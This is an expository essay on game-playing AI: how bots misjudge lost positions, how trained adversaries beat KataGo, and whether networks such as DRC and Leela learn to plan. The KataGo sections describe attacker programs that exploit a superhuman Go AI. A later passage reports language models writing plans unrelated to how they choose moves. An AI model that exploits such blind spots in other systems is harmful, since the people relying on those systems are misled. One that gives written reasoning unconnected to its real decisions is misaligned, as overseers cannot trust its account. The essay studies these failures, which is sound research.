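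To see the harm, suppose the value function gives the impossible position a 30% chance, while another purchase leads to a real position with a real 20% chance. The bot would choose the purchase that loses for certain. (These percentages are invented.)

This bot had an explicit search, and its reward depended only on the game's result. It still treated a lost game as ongoing, because nothing in the search checked whether a base had fallen. Lam and colleagues say one could also blame the search procedure, which should have counted such a low health value as zero and stopped. The value function had little chance to unlearn this error in ordinary play, since real games contain no positions after the end.

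The bot also made mistakes about what would happen during the game. The transition model sometimes predicted that a damaged base would regain health, although damage in Tug of War is permanent. It also predicted enemy soldiers that none of the enemy's buildings could produce. In another case, it predicted different numbers of soldiers in the lower lane for two plans that changed only the upper lane.

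The researchers wrote a script to look for the health mistake in every search tree from six lost games. In four of the games, the bot predicted that a base's health would rise one decision before the point where it was about to lose. Some of the predicted rises were larger than 10%. The researchers also show one example of the search continuing past a destroyed base, but they don't report how often this happened.

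Finding the mistake in four of six games suggests that it may have caused defeats, but the script didn't check games that the bot won. If the mistake is just as common in those games, it may not have caused the defeats. The researchers' explanation fits the invented frequencies above. Late in training the bot usually won, so its own bases were rarely close to destruction, and the transition model had few such positions to learn from.

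### The Go program that passed too early

The clearest measurements of a program's misplaced confidence come from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. The game ends when both pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not have saved them, and remove them before counting. Computer programs usually score the board as it stands. Under the rules in the experiments below, a player can lose a huge territory by passing without capturing a few dead enemy stones.

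KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker program just to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board. Most people would have considered the game won for KataGo. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and KataGo lost on the count.

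This worked when KataGo chose its moves directly from its policy, without tree search. Even so, it played about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times, although after its final stone its value function estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

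Wang and colleagues reject the defence that KataGo was playing by human rules, under which it had won. They had switched off the options that make KataGo play more like a person, and its network received the scoring rules as part of its input. KataGo had also trained under many variants of the rules, and the one used in these games, or a close relative, was the most common. Its developer, David Wu, estimated that these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or 10 to 20% counting versions that differ only in details irrelevant to the attack.

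The researchers suspect that the positions were too unlike those in self-play. A strong opponent doesn't scatter hopeless stones over the board and then pass, so the training games rarely showed how those stones would affect the score. A network can learn to score such positions. Just before the end, the attacker's own value function predicted that the attacker would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%. The attacker had trained on positions of this kind, with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

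KataGo needed to examine only 32 positions per move to stop the attack, probably because the bad outcome was just two moves away. Two passes in a row end the game, so when the search tries a pass and the opponent's pass in reply, it takes the result from the actual rules instead of the value function. The Tug of War bot also searched, but its search had no such check.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the outcome. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,600 test games against the same attacker. But in standoffs where whoever plays first loses stones, the rule made KataGo play when it should have passed.

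When the researchers trained a new attacker against the protected version, it found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The scoring rule played no part this time. KataGo failed to predict that it would lose the stones, and search helped much less. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

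KataGo's developer has since added positions from this attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the newer versions defended well against the old attacker but not against newly trained ones. One attacker won 56% of its games against the strongest version of May 2024, which examined 65,536 positions per move. New attackers also beat a bot produced by nine rounds of alternately training the attacker and the defender, and another that used a different type of network. These experiments concern captured stones, so they don't show whether newer versions still pass too early when they play without search.

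Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with its own strengths and blind spots. The exploiters in AlphaStar's league were meant to prevent this. The Go results suggest that removing one weakness in this way may leave related ones in place, although nobody has run the same experiment on a StarCraft II bot.

### When every move looks like a win

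An accurate value function can also be of little use. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a chess network that sometimes played indecisively in won positions because it rated many moves as equally winning.

Suppose a program has a king and queen against a lone king. One move leads to checkmate in 5 moves, another in 15, and a third just keeps the queen safe. If the program will eventually win whichever move it plays, the correct chance of winning is 100% for all three. Tiny errors in its estimates then determine which move it makes, and it may move the queen away and back repeatedly. The game can end in a draw even though each of these moves kept the win, because a chess player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

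Discounting makes it harder for a bot to learn from distant defeats, but it helps here because it gives faster wins a higher value. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, checkmate in 5 moves is worth 0.95 and checkmate in 15 is worth 0.86. Without discounting, both are worth 1.

AlphaStar's reward for winning was not discounted, so it gained nothing by finishing a beaten opponent quickly, as long as it still won. This could explain why it left a base standing in the game that a forum poster remembered, as could habits copied from people. But delay is risky in StarCraft II, because an opponent left alone for a few minutes can rebuild or hide a building. If AlphaStar had lost enough training games this way, its estimates would have been higher for a quick finish even without discounting.

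### Telling the errors apart in a lost base race

These failures can look the same to someone watching the game, since in each the bot has a strong position, makes some pointless moves and loses. A researcher with the trained network and a saved game could tell them apart. The table shows how for the constructed base race, in which the bot attacks with all 40 units and loses its last building just before second 42.

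| Error | What the estimate would look like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong idea of what ends the game | It stays high while the last building is falling | Add a spare building in a far corner and see whether the estimate changes |
| A wrong forecast of what will happen | It is low at second 41 but high at second 30, when defenders could no longer get home in time | Compare estimates from different moments of the same game |
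| A correct estimate that doesn't rank the moves | It is about right, but nearly the same for every order | Carry out each order for a few seconds and compare the new estimates |

At second 18, the time in the middle row, the bot can still win by sending 15 units home, so a high estimate at that point is a mistake only if the bot usually keeps attacking instead.

A weakness of the spare-building test is that the edited position may be unlike any in training, and KataGo's estimates show that a network's confidence is unreliable in such positions. A safer test would compare pairs of real games that differ mainly in whether one side had a hidden building.

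Even an estimate that passes every test may not help, because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used their policies to choose actions, not a forecast of who would win. After a correct warning at second 18, the bot would bring the 15 units home only if its policy had already learned in training to respond to such positions.

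## Whether trained networks plan without being built to

Nobody gave AlphaStar or OpenAI Five a procedure for planning. Their networks turn observations and memory into an action, but a large network does a lot of calculation to do so, and some of it could amount to planning. If so, the bot in the invented base race could predict that its last building is about to fall and send 15 units home, even if it had never met such a race in training. People were already arguing about whether networks could plan this way when DeepMind published AlphaStar's ladder results in 2019. Researchers have since looked for plans inside several game-playing networks, and the clearest cases are one that solves box-pushing puzzles and one that plays chess.

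### The dispute over AlphaStar

*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer orthonormal, argues that AlphaStar hardly does the "strategy" part of a strategy game. It plays a few solid openings for each race and controls its units superbly, but in the replays it seems neither creative nor especially responsive to its opponent. According to the post, this is because AlphaStar has no representation of thoughts like "if I did X then they could do Y".

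Training substitutes for such thoughts. Suppose many agents in the league do X, and another agent finds the reply Y and starts beating them. Training then replaces the agents that do X with agents that do something safer. The remaining agents play as if they had foreseen Y, although none of them considered it.

An agent can inherit a reply to a strategy in this way only if some other agent has tried that strategy. The number of replies to learn also grows very quickly. If each side has 10 sensible plans at every exchange (an invented figure), there are 100 combinations after one exchange and a million after three. A player who can reason needs to think through only the few that matter in the current game. orthonormal thought that exploring as many strategies as people do could take more computing than even DeepMind could afford. The post concludes that known designs for reinforcement learning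 could never achieve genuine causal reasoning. At best, they could use a great deal of computing to weed out bad strategies and end up with a policy that acts the same way.

Commenters disputed this general conclusion. One pointed to the policy network of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. The commenter said this network plays Go at a professional level without tree search and handles positions that never appeared in training well, so it can't have learned a separate reply for each one. The commenter saw causal reasoning as another kind of computation, which training could eventually find through small adjustments if the network were large enough. AlphaStar's policy, with roughly 80 million adjustable numbers, may have been too small for this.

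Another commenter replied that AlphaGo Zero had learned from the output of a tree search, so it learned from variations that were searched but never played, as well as from the games it played. StarCraft bots have no such search to learn from, because the game is so hard to search. The first commenter thought that search mainly makes training more stable and perhaps ten times faster.

Both sides expect good play in familiar positions, where a remembered reply looks the same as a calculated one. Unfamiliar positions are more informative, but they don't settle the question. A bot may play one well because a habit happens to fit, or it may plan and still lose because its forecasts are wrong, as the Tug of War bot did.

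Better evidence has to come from inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish a plan, any sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. The base race calls for a search because the bot must compare attacking with all 40 units to attacking with 25.

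If researchers found such a comparison inside AlphaStar, and could change its orders by altering the comparison, orthonormal would be wrong about AlphaStar. If they searched carefully in positions where planning would have prevented a loss and found only memorized replies, orthonormal would be right. Even then, a larger network might still learn to plan.

### What OpenAI Five's memory reveals

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) was the first attempt to find plans in a large game bot. It examined the memory of OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2. The bot keeps a list of numbers for each hero, called the hidden state, and updates it at every decision. The researchers trained small networks, called decoders, to predict future events from these numbers, including the hero destroying a tower, the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings,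 and the hero reaching a certain part of the map.

A decoder needs a target to learn from. For each event, the researchers used

y_t = max(γ·y_(t+1), x_t)

where x_t is 1 if the event happens in the next frame and 0 otherwise. The target y is therefore 1 just before the event and shrinks with every step further back. They set γ to 1 − 1/900. If this applies to each of the bot's 7.5 decisions a second, the target is 0.61 a minute before a tower falls and 0.47 a minute and a half before. For events beyond the end of a 34-second training piece, the decoder relied on its own prediction at that point, as the forecast of the winner did.

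The researchers tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the bot played against itself. Predictions of the team's own successes were best at about version 10,000 of the bot, while predictions of the enemy's successes kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. The bot in the base race needs this second kind of prediction to know that it is about to lose a building. The decoders could also make predictions earlier with later versions of the bot, and Raiman and colleagues report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

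They also ran the decoders on the two games against OG. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, the decoders predicted attacks on two towers in turn. When an enemy hero came to defend the second tower, the prediction disappeared.

These observations could come from a bot that makes a plan and gives it up when circumstances change, or from a bot with two habits: gathering and walking towards a weakly defended tower, and turning away when a defender appears. Five healthy heroes walking down the middle of the map will probably attack a tower there within a minute. If the hidden state records the heroes' positions and directions, a decoder can learn to predict the attack even if the bot never does.

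Raiman and colleagues don't report whether a decoder trained on the raw game data would predict the towers as well as one trained on the hidden state. If it did, the hidden state would add nothing to the prediction, although the better results with later versions of the bot suggest that its training contributed something. They also didn't change the hidden state to see whether the bot would attack a different tower. Even if it had, this would have shown only that the bot holds one intention, not that it compares options.

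Ninety seconds is about 3% of a 45-minute game and 11% of the bot's 14-minute reward horizon. However, the bot may have had longer plans that the decoders missed. Under the same assumption about γ, an event ten minutes away has a target of less than 0.01, which is hard to distinguish from no event. For the base race, planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead would be enough, since the defeat comes 24 seconds after the last chance to turn back.

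Recent work on language models gives another reason to be careful with plans that an observer can read. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that language models write out deep searches when choosing moves, but that the shallow part alone best explains their choices. In one example from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a language model trained by reinforcement learning plays on a three-by-three board. It writes out a plan to force a win and chooses the best move, but it miscounts the pieces in the same text. The written plan may therefore have had little to do with how the model found the move.

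### A puzzle solver that plans

To find out whether a network uses a plan, researchers can change the plan inside the network and see whether its moves change. They have done this most thoroughly for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC to play Sokoban by trial and error. "Model-free" means that they gave it no model of the game for trying out moves. They looked for signs of planning in its behaviour and found that it did well on new levels even after training on few. It also solved considerably more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which shouldn't help a network that relies on fixed reflexes.

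DRC has a small block of memory for every square of the board. The memory is arranged in three layers, and information passes between neighbouring squares in each layer. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million adjustable numbers, less than a hundredth as many as the final version of OpenAI Five.

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network on 250 million moves, then tested whether its memory for each square recorded the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They used probes, very simple classifiers that multiply the 32 numbers stored for a square by learned weights and choose whichever direction, or "never", has the highest total. Each probe has only 160 weights, too few for much calculation of its own.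 Probes trained on the board instead of the network's memory, the comparison missing from the Dota 2 study, did far worse, so the network had evidently worked out the routes itself.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions on the board, the directions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network extended several paths at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels it first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The paths also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

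For the decisive test, they built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the player's path and 200 for a box's path. Left alone, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the network's memory for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to its memory for the square where the long route begins. They counted a trial as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

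| Layer changed | Player's path, learned patterns | Player's path, random patterns | Box's path, learned patterns | Box's path, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied a lot between sets, so these averages are rough, but the learned patterns worked much more often in every case. The network therefore acts on the routes in its memory, which a decoder alone could not have shown.

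These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on 24,000 positions from hard levels, trying to make the network push a box in a different direction. They succeeded in 49.3% of cases on average. Many failures were attempts to cause a push that would have ruined the level, which the network tended not to make. When they tried all three other directions and counted a position as a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

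Their probe predicted over 90% of the box movements 50 steps in advance. Half the levels in the training set take 30 steps or fewer, so the plan often covers the entire puzzle.

Near the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Its plan is worse than usual when a circle begins and improves faster than usual while the network walks. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The network seems to have learned to circle to get more time to calculate, because a hasty push can lose the level.

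### Choosing between two routes

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network compares plans by their value, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a second study of the same network, came closer to finding a search. The researchers could read the plan from individual memory channels without a probe. A channel holds one number for each square, and a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

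Of the 96 channels, 59 carry the plan. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%. The number of channels erased therefore does not fully explain the difference.

The connections between channels show how the network makes a plan. Some extend a path by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones let it turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along the path and erase its last few steps so another route can replace it. So the network has learned part of the rules of movement, although nobody trained it to predict the next position.

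In one level, two equally good routes lead from a box to its target, and both appear in the network's memory at first. The route with slightly higher numbers then suppresses the other within about two steps. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the suppression, both routes stayed active. So the network holds alternatives and chooses between them, which is close to what the base race requires.

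However, the network chooses between routes crudely. The reward penalises every step, but the numbers in the plan channels don't reflect a path's length. The network usually prefers the shorter route only because it extends every path at the same speed, so the shorter one connects first. This works well in Sokoban, but in the base race the equivalent rule would be to choose whichever attack reaches an enemy building soonest, which would favour sending all 40 units.

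The Sokoban experiments are strong evidence against orthonormal's general claim. The network had no search to imitate, but it learned by trial and error to lay out future moves, reject those that fail and choose one of the rest. One could reply that genuine causal reasoning means more than finding routes on a grid, but then the claim needs a definition of causal reasoning that an experiment could test.

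### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban has no opponent, so its plans never involve the "they could do Y" in orthonormal's example, but chess plans do. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program built around a neural network, normally uses tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network alone. That network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million adjustable numbers. It keeps separate information for each of the board's 64 squares.

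The test used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has one winning first move, followed by a known best line. The first half-move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move. If Leela looks ahead, it should have information about the third half-move before playing the first.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece moved, in which the puzzle's winning move was no longer as good. They then copied the network's information about a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network then gave the winning move a lower probability, the information about that square must have mattered.

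They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Patching the square where the third half-move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average in one of the middle layers. For a move that starts at 50%, this gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13

or 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

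They also found that one of the 4,096 connections in a small part of the network carries information from the square of the third half-move back to the square of the first. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. This did more harm than setting all the other 4,095 to zero. A probe also identified the third half-move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

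These experiments followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not show whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disturbing the information about the third half-move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This would be expected if the network weighed the later consequences of both moves, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single solution.

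Cruz also found that Leela looks further ahead. The fifth half-move affected its choice in most types of puzzle, and he found weak traces of the seventh, the player's fourth move in the line. How far it looked depended on the kind of position, and some parts of the network mattered mainly when checkmate was near. He acknowledges that he can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned many short patterns of sacrifice, capture and mate might produce similar results.

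The Leela result also doesn't resolve the objection about AlphaGo Zero, because Leela's policy network learned to imitate the results of a tree search by an earlier version. It shows that a network can learn part of a search procedure and use it in one pass, but AlphaStar had no such procedure to imitate.

### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can look ahead correctly and still make the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move Leela would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, Leela ranked the winning move first at some layer but ultimately chose a different one. These failures were not rare, since Leela solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same difficulty criteria.

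The researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the failed puzzles. The third half-move still mattered, the same connection still carried information back to the first, and a probe could still predict the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value function, which shares most of the network with the policy, rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

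In 87% of these puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, so the player falls behind in material before winning. Leela mostly played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's last layers put increasing weight on safety, such as reducing the opponent's threats. When they weakened this preference inside the network, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. It also missed some puzzles it had previously solved, so the preference is useful in many positions.

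Leela's training doesn't seem to have rewarded these mistakes. When the researchers ran the failed puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training examples, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. If such positions had come up in training, Leela would have learned to play the right move. They probably never did, so Leela followed a habit that works in ordinary games.

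AlphaStar may have lost its base race in the same way. A network could predict that its last building will fall and still keep attacking, because attacking with the larger army is right in almost every game it has played. AlphaStar's wandering troops therefore don't show whether it failed to predict the defeat or predicted it and followed the habit anyway.

### From puzzles to strategy games

Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well, and DRC is a good match for the game because each square of the board has its own place in the network's memory. A path on the board therefore becomes a path through that memory. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) found that DRC solved far more Sokoban levels than the other methods they compared, and they attribute this to how well its design fits the game. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more ordinary network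 for Sokoban and in a DRC agent for a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any given game.

A network that doesn't plan also does worse in almost every Sokoban level. The training set has 900,000 levels with different layouts, so memorised routes are of little use, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Training therefore favours networks that work out the route first. In StarCraft II, a bot with good habits and excellent unit control can win most of its games without planning like this. Planning a base race would help it only in the rare games that contain one. A larger network wouldn't change this unless planning also helped it win ordinary games.

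The number of decisions is another obstacle. Fifty steps cover an entire Sokoban level, but OpenAI Five makes 50 decisions in under seven seconds. AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions in five seconds on the ladder, so 50 actions took it at least 11 seconds. At that rate, planning 24 seconds ahead in the base race means considering about 100 of its own actions, as well as the opponent's. A bot could reduce the number of steps by planning in larger ones, such as "send 15 soldiers home", and the tower predictions from OpenAI Five suggest that its memory might hold something of this kind. Nobody has shown that a bot compares two such large steps.

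How far a network can plan also seems to depend on the size of the problems it trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted DRC to larger boards and tested it on simple but long zigzag corridors. It solved all of them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 on, however long it could wait. In the later study, they made the connections that extend a path 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. It had already learned the right procedure but couldn't keep a plan stable over such distances without this change.

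Hidden information may be the largest difference. In Sokoban and chess, the network sees the whole position, so each plan starts from one known state. In StarCraft, the opponent's army and last building may be anywhere in the fog of war. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) points out that sound look-ahead in such games must consider the whole distribution of possible states. If the hidden building in the base race could be in any of six places, the bot would have to judge how long the search might take in each case before deciding how many soldiers it could spare. None of the experiments on Sokoban or Leela tested planning with hidden information.

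These results make it plausible that a bot like AlphaStar could learn to look a short way ahead in situations that came up often in training, such as a fight or an attack on a base. They give little reason to expect that it would reliably compare plans in a rare base race. No one seems to have published this kind of experiment on AlphaStar, so it is unknown whether it made any such comparison.

Someone with the trained network could run the experiment fairly easily. They could load a base race just before the last chance to turn back and use a probe to check whether the network predicts the loss of its last building. If it doesn't, they could add the pattern for that prediction to its memory and watch the army. If some of the soldiers then went home, the network could already respond correctly to the prediction and had only failed to make it. If the whole army kept attacking, they would next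 need to check whether the prediction affects the network's orders at all.

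## Giving the bot an explicit plan

Developers can try to build planning into a bot if training doesn't reliably produce it. Tree search worked for chess and Go, but it is poorly suited to a full strategy game. Several research groups have therefore had one program choose among a few broad plans and left the details to scripts or a trained network. Since 2023, some have used language models to choose the plan.

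### Too many moves to search

DeepMind estimated that AlphaStar's interface allows about 10^26 legal actions at an average step. This is far below Ontañón and colleagues' estimate for the original StarCraft, because AlphaStar gives one order at a time. There are still about 10^52 ways to play two steps, without counting the opponent's actions. In the constructed base race, the bot must turn back 24 seconds before its defeat, which is about 100 actions at AlphaStar's ladder speed, or about 10^2,600 possible sequences.

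A search program can examine only the actions that a trained network rates highly, as AlphaGo did. This reduces the computation at each step but not the number of steps. With only two options at each of 100 steps, there would still be about 10^30 possible sequences, and a game can take tens of thousands of steps.

Because of the fog of war, the program would have to repeat the search for several guesses about what is hidden. The search can also give wrong results if its model of the game is faulty, as happened with the Tug of War bot.

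### Searching through scripts instead of moves

In this research, a script is a small hand-written function that takes the game state and a unit and returns an action for that unit. *Portfolio Search and Optimization for General Strategy Game-Playing* (2021) uses six scripts, including "attack the closest enemy", "attack the weakest enemy" and "run to friends". The program searches for the best script to apply next, and that script determines the move.

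If 40 soldiers can each take one of five actions, together they have 5^40 options, or about 10^28. Limiting each soldier to one of two scripts reduces this to 2^40, or about 10^12, which is still too many to try. Portfolio Greedy Search, which *Asymmetric Action Abstractions for Multi-Unit Control in Adversarial Real-Time Games* (2017) describes step by step, starts by assigning a script to every soldier. It then changes one soldier's script at a time and keeps the changes that improve the predicted result. One pass through the army takes 80 trials, two for each soldier.

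The base race becomes manageable in the same way. The bot could choose among three plans: attack with everyone, send 15 soldiers home, or send everyone home. If it chooses again every ten seconds, it has 3^5 = 243 ways to play the next 50 seconds. If the opponent also has three plans, there are 59,049 combinations, which a computer with a fast copy of the game could examine.

The bot can avoid defeat without choosing the best plan in its list. Under the earlier assumptions, attacking with everyone loses just before second 42, and sending 15 soldiers home wins at second 68. Sending everyone home also wins, but not until second 83. The 40 soldiers take 15 seconds to get home, three to kill the 12 raiders, 15 to walk back and another 50 to find and destroy the buildings.

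The search must look far enough ahead. If it stops 30 seconds into the full attack, the bot has destroyed 11 of 12 enemy buildings and lost three of its own. The search then depends on a value function to rate this position as losing, so the bot can still choose the wrong plan if the value function is wrong about who is ahead.

The bot also can't choose a plan that no script proposes. None of the six scripts above distinguishes buildings from soldiers, for example, so a developer would have to add a script for guarding the last building. *Asymmetric Action Abstractions* eases this restriction by letting a selected group of units use actions outside the scripts while the other units follow the scripts.

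*Combining Strategic Learning and Tactical Search in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2017) tested a combination of two search methods in microRTS. Puppet Search handles strategy by looking ahead through the choices left open in scripts, and NaïveMCTS controls the fights. The two shared the available time, and the best split gave 20% to strategy and 80% to fighting.

The researchers then ran Puppet Search for ten seconds on many positions and trained a network to predict its choice. The network picked the same option 73% of the time and one of the best two 95% of the time, and it took about three milliseconds. The version with the network spent the saved time on the fights and scored 56.7% against the version with Puppet Search. A bot can therefore learn strategy from a planner and play slightly better than it does with the planner itself. But the network learned from a sample of positions, so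 its choices in a rare base race may be no better than AlphaStar's.

Search hasn't dominated microRTS since. When Leenders and colleagues ran a tournament among 14 bots, the trained network RAISocketAI came first. TMA, the winner of the 2024 competition, came second with four hand-written scripts and a fixed rule for choosing among them. Droplet, which combines scripts with tree search, came seventh. One bot's result is weak evidence about search in general, but TMA's result shows that a bot can do well with a good rule for choosing scripts.

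### A strategist and an executor

Scripts control units less skilfully than the best trained networks, so a developer can keep the small set of plans and train a network to carry them out. The part that sets the goal is often called the strategist, and the part that moves the units is the executor.

*Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Zerg bot divided into five parts. After a fixed two-minute opening, one trained network decided every five seconds what to build. Another decided every ten seconds where to send the army. Scripts managed the workers, controlled the fights and sent out scouts.

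The bot won 86% of 100 games against the built-in opponent Harder when both sides could see the whole map, and 92% with the fog of war. The year before, Vinyals and colleagues' bots had failed to beat the easiest opponent. Lee and colleagues got their best results by training one network while keeping the other fixed. When both networks learned together, the bot won at most 31% of its games against Harder.

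Lee and colleagues rewarded the bot for changes in the difference between the two sides' supply, not for winning. Like Burr's reward, theirs is higher for the better plan in the constructed base race, but it is also high when the bot loses with 40 soldiers alive.

But this bot couldn't have carried out the better plan, because its tactics network chose a single destination for all its armies. Splitting a bot into a strategist and an executor helps only if the strategist can express the plan the position requires.

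### Commands with a test of obedience

Leenders and colleagues built a more flexible strategist for microRTS. At any time it has four commands in force, one from each row of this table:

| Subject | Possible commands | Example of success |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | stabilize, grow, hold, build a second barracks | Grow: at least one more worker within 300 time steps |
| Army | light, heavy or ranged soldiers, or any two of these | Heavy: at least three new soldiers, 75% or more of them heavy |
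| Posture | offense, defense, split, flank | Offense: most of the army near enemy targets for at least half the measured time |
| Workers | economy only, harass | Harass: a worker in the enemy's half for 40 measured steps in a row |

There are 4 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 192 combinations. Every command has a deadline, and the program records whether the command succeeds, fails or times out. It excludes commands that the strategist replaces early, and it measures posture only while the bot has enough soldiers to obey.

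"Most of the army" means at least 55%. In the base race, the full attack meets this definition, but so does keeping 25 of the 40 soldiers on the attack and sending 15 home. A strategist that ordered "offense" would therefore leave the decisive choice between these two moves to the executor.

The usual way to make an executor obey commands is to add a bonus for doing so to its reward. Leenders and colleagues object that in a game against an opponent, this bonus competes with winning. In their own system, obeying a command usually earns 12 points in the reward for obedience, while a win earns 10 in the reward for the game. If they had added the two rewards together, obeying one command would usually have been worth more than winning. The bonus also doesn't establish whether the bot followed the command.

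They instead asked for the best possible play on the condition that the bot carries out each command successfully at least 80% of the time. During training, the program keeps a weight λ for each command and adjusts it after a batch of play:

new λ = old λ + 0.01 × (0.8 − success rate)

The training procedure puts game performance and obedience on the same scale, multiplies obedience by a weight, λ, and adds the two. Each command has its own λ, which starts at 0.3 and stays between 0.05 and 1. If the bot obeys a command 60% of the time, λ rises by 0.002 per update and would take 350 updates to go from 0.3 to 1. If the bot obeys it 90% of the time, λ falls by 0.001 per update, so a command has less influence on what the bot learns once the bot obeys it reliably. If the success rate for a command stays below target and stops improving, the program temporarily cuts that command's λ to the minimum.

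This reduces the conflict with winning but doesn't remove it. At the end of training, the weight on the command to make light soldiers was still 0.83, so obeying it counted almost as much as playing well.

All 16 success rates finished between 75% and 100%, yet some commands did nothing. Leenders and colleagues tested five commands by starting from a mid-game position, changing one command, and comparing the result with a game where they left it unchanged. When ordered to make heavy or ranged soldiers, the bot made only that type. When told to "grow", it made 1.3 more workers on average. "Harass" had no measurable effect on where workers went, and the attack command did not move the army. The researchers conclude that training should use such comparisons to measure whether a bot obeys its commands.

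### How the strategist chooses

The strategist keeps a table of past results for each known type of opponent, stage of the game, relative army size and combination of commands. From what the bot has seen, such as the enemy's buildings and soldiers, it estimates how likely each type of opponent is. The score of a combination g is

q(g) = Σ b(r) × w(r, g)

where b(r) is the estimated probability that the opponent is of type r, and w(r, g) is the estimated chance of winning against that type with g. The table covers only opponents from training, so the strategist treats a new one as a mixture of those.

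Suppose the opponent is a rusher with probability 70% and a slower player with probability 30% (the figures are invented). Light soldiers win 90% of games against the first type and 50% against the second, for a score of 0.78. Ranged soldiers win 60% and 100%, for a score of 0.72. The strategist picks light soldiers. If it had already ordered ranged soldiers, it would switch, because it changes commands when doing so improves the score by more than 0.03.

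During training, the strategist also has to try combinations with few results so far. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws each combination's chance of winning at random from a range that narrows as results accumulate. It then picks the least-used combination among those that score within 0.05 of the best.

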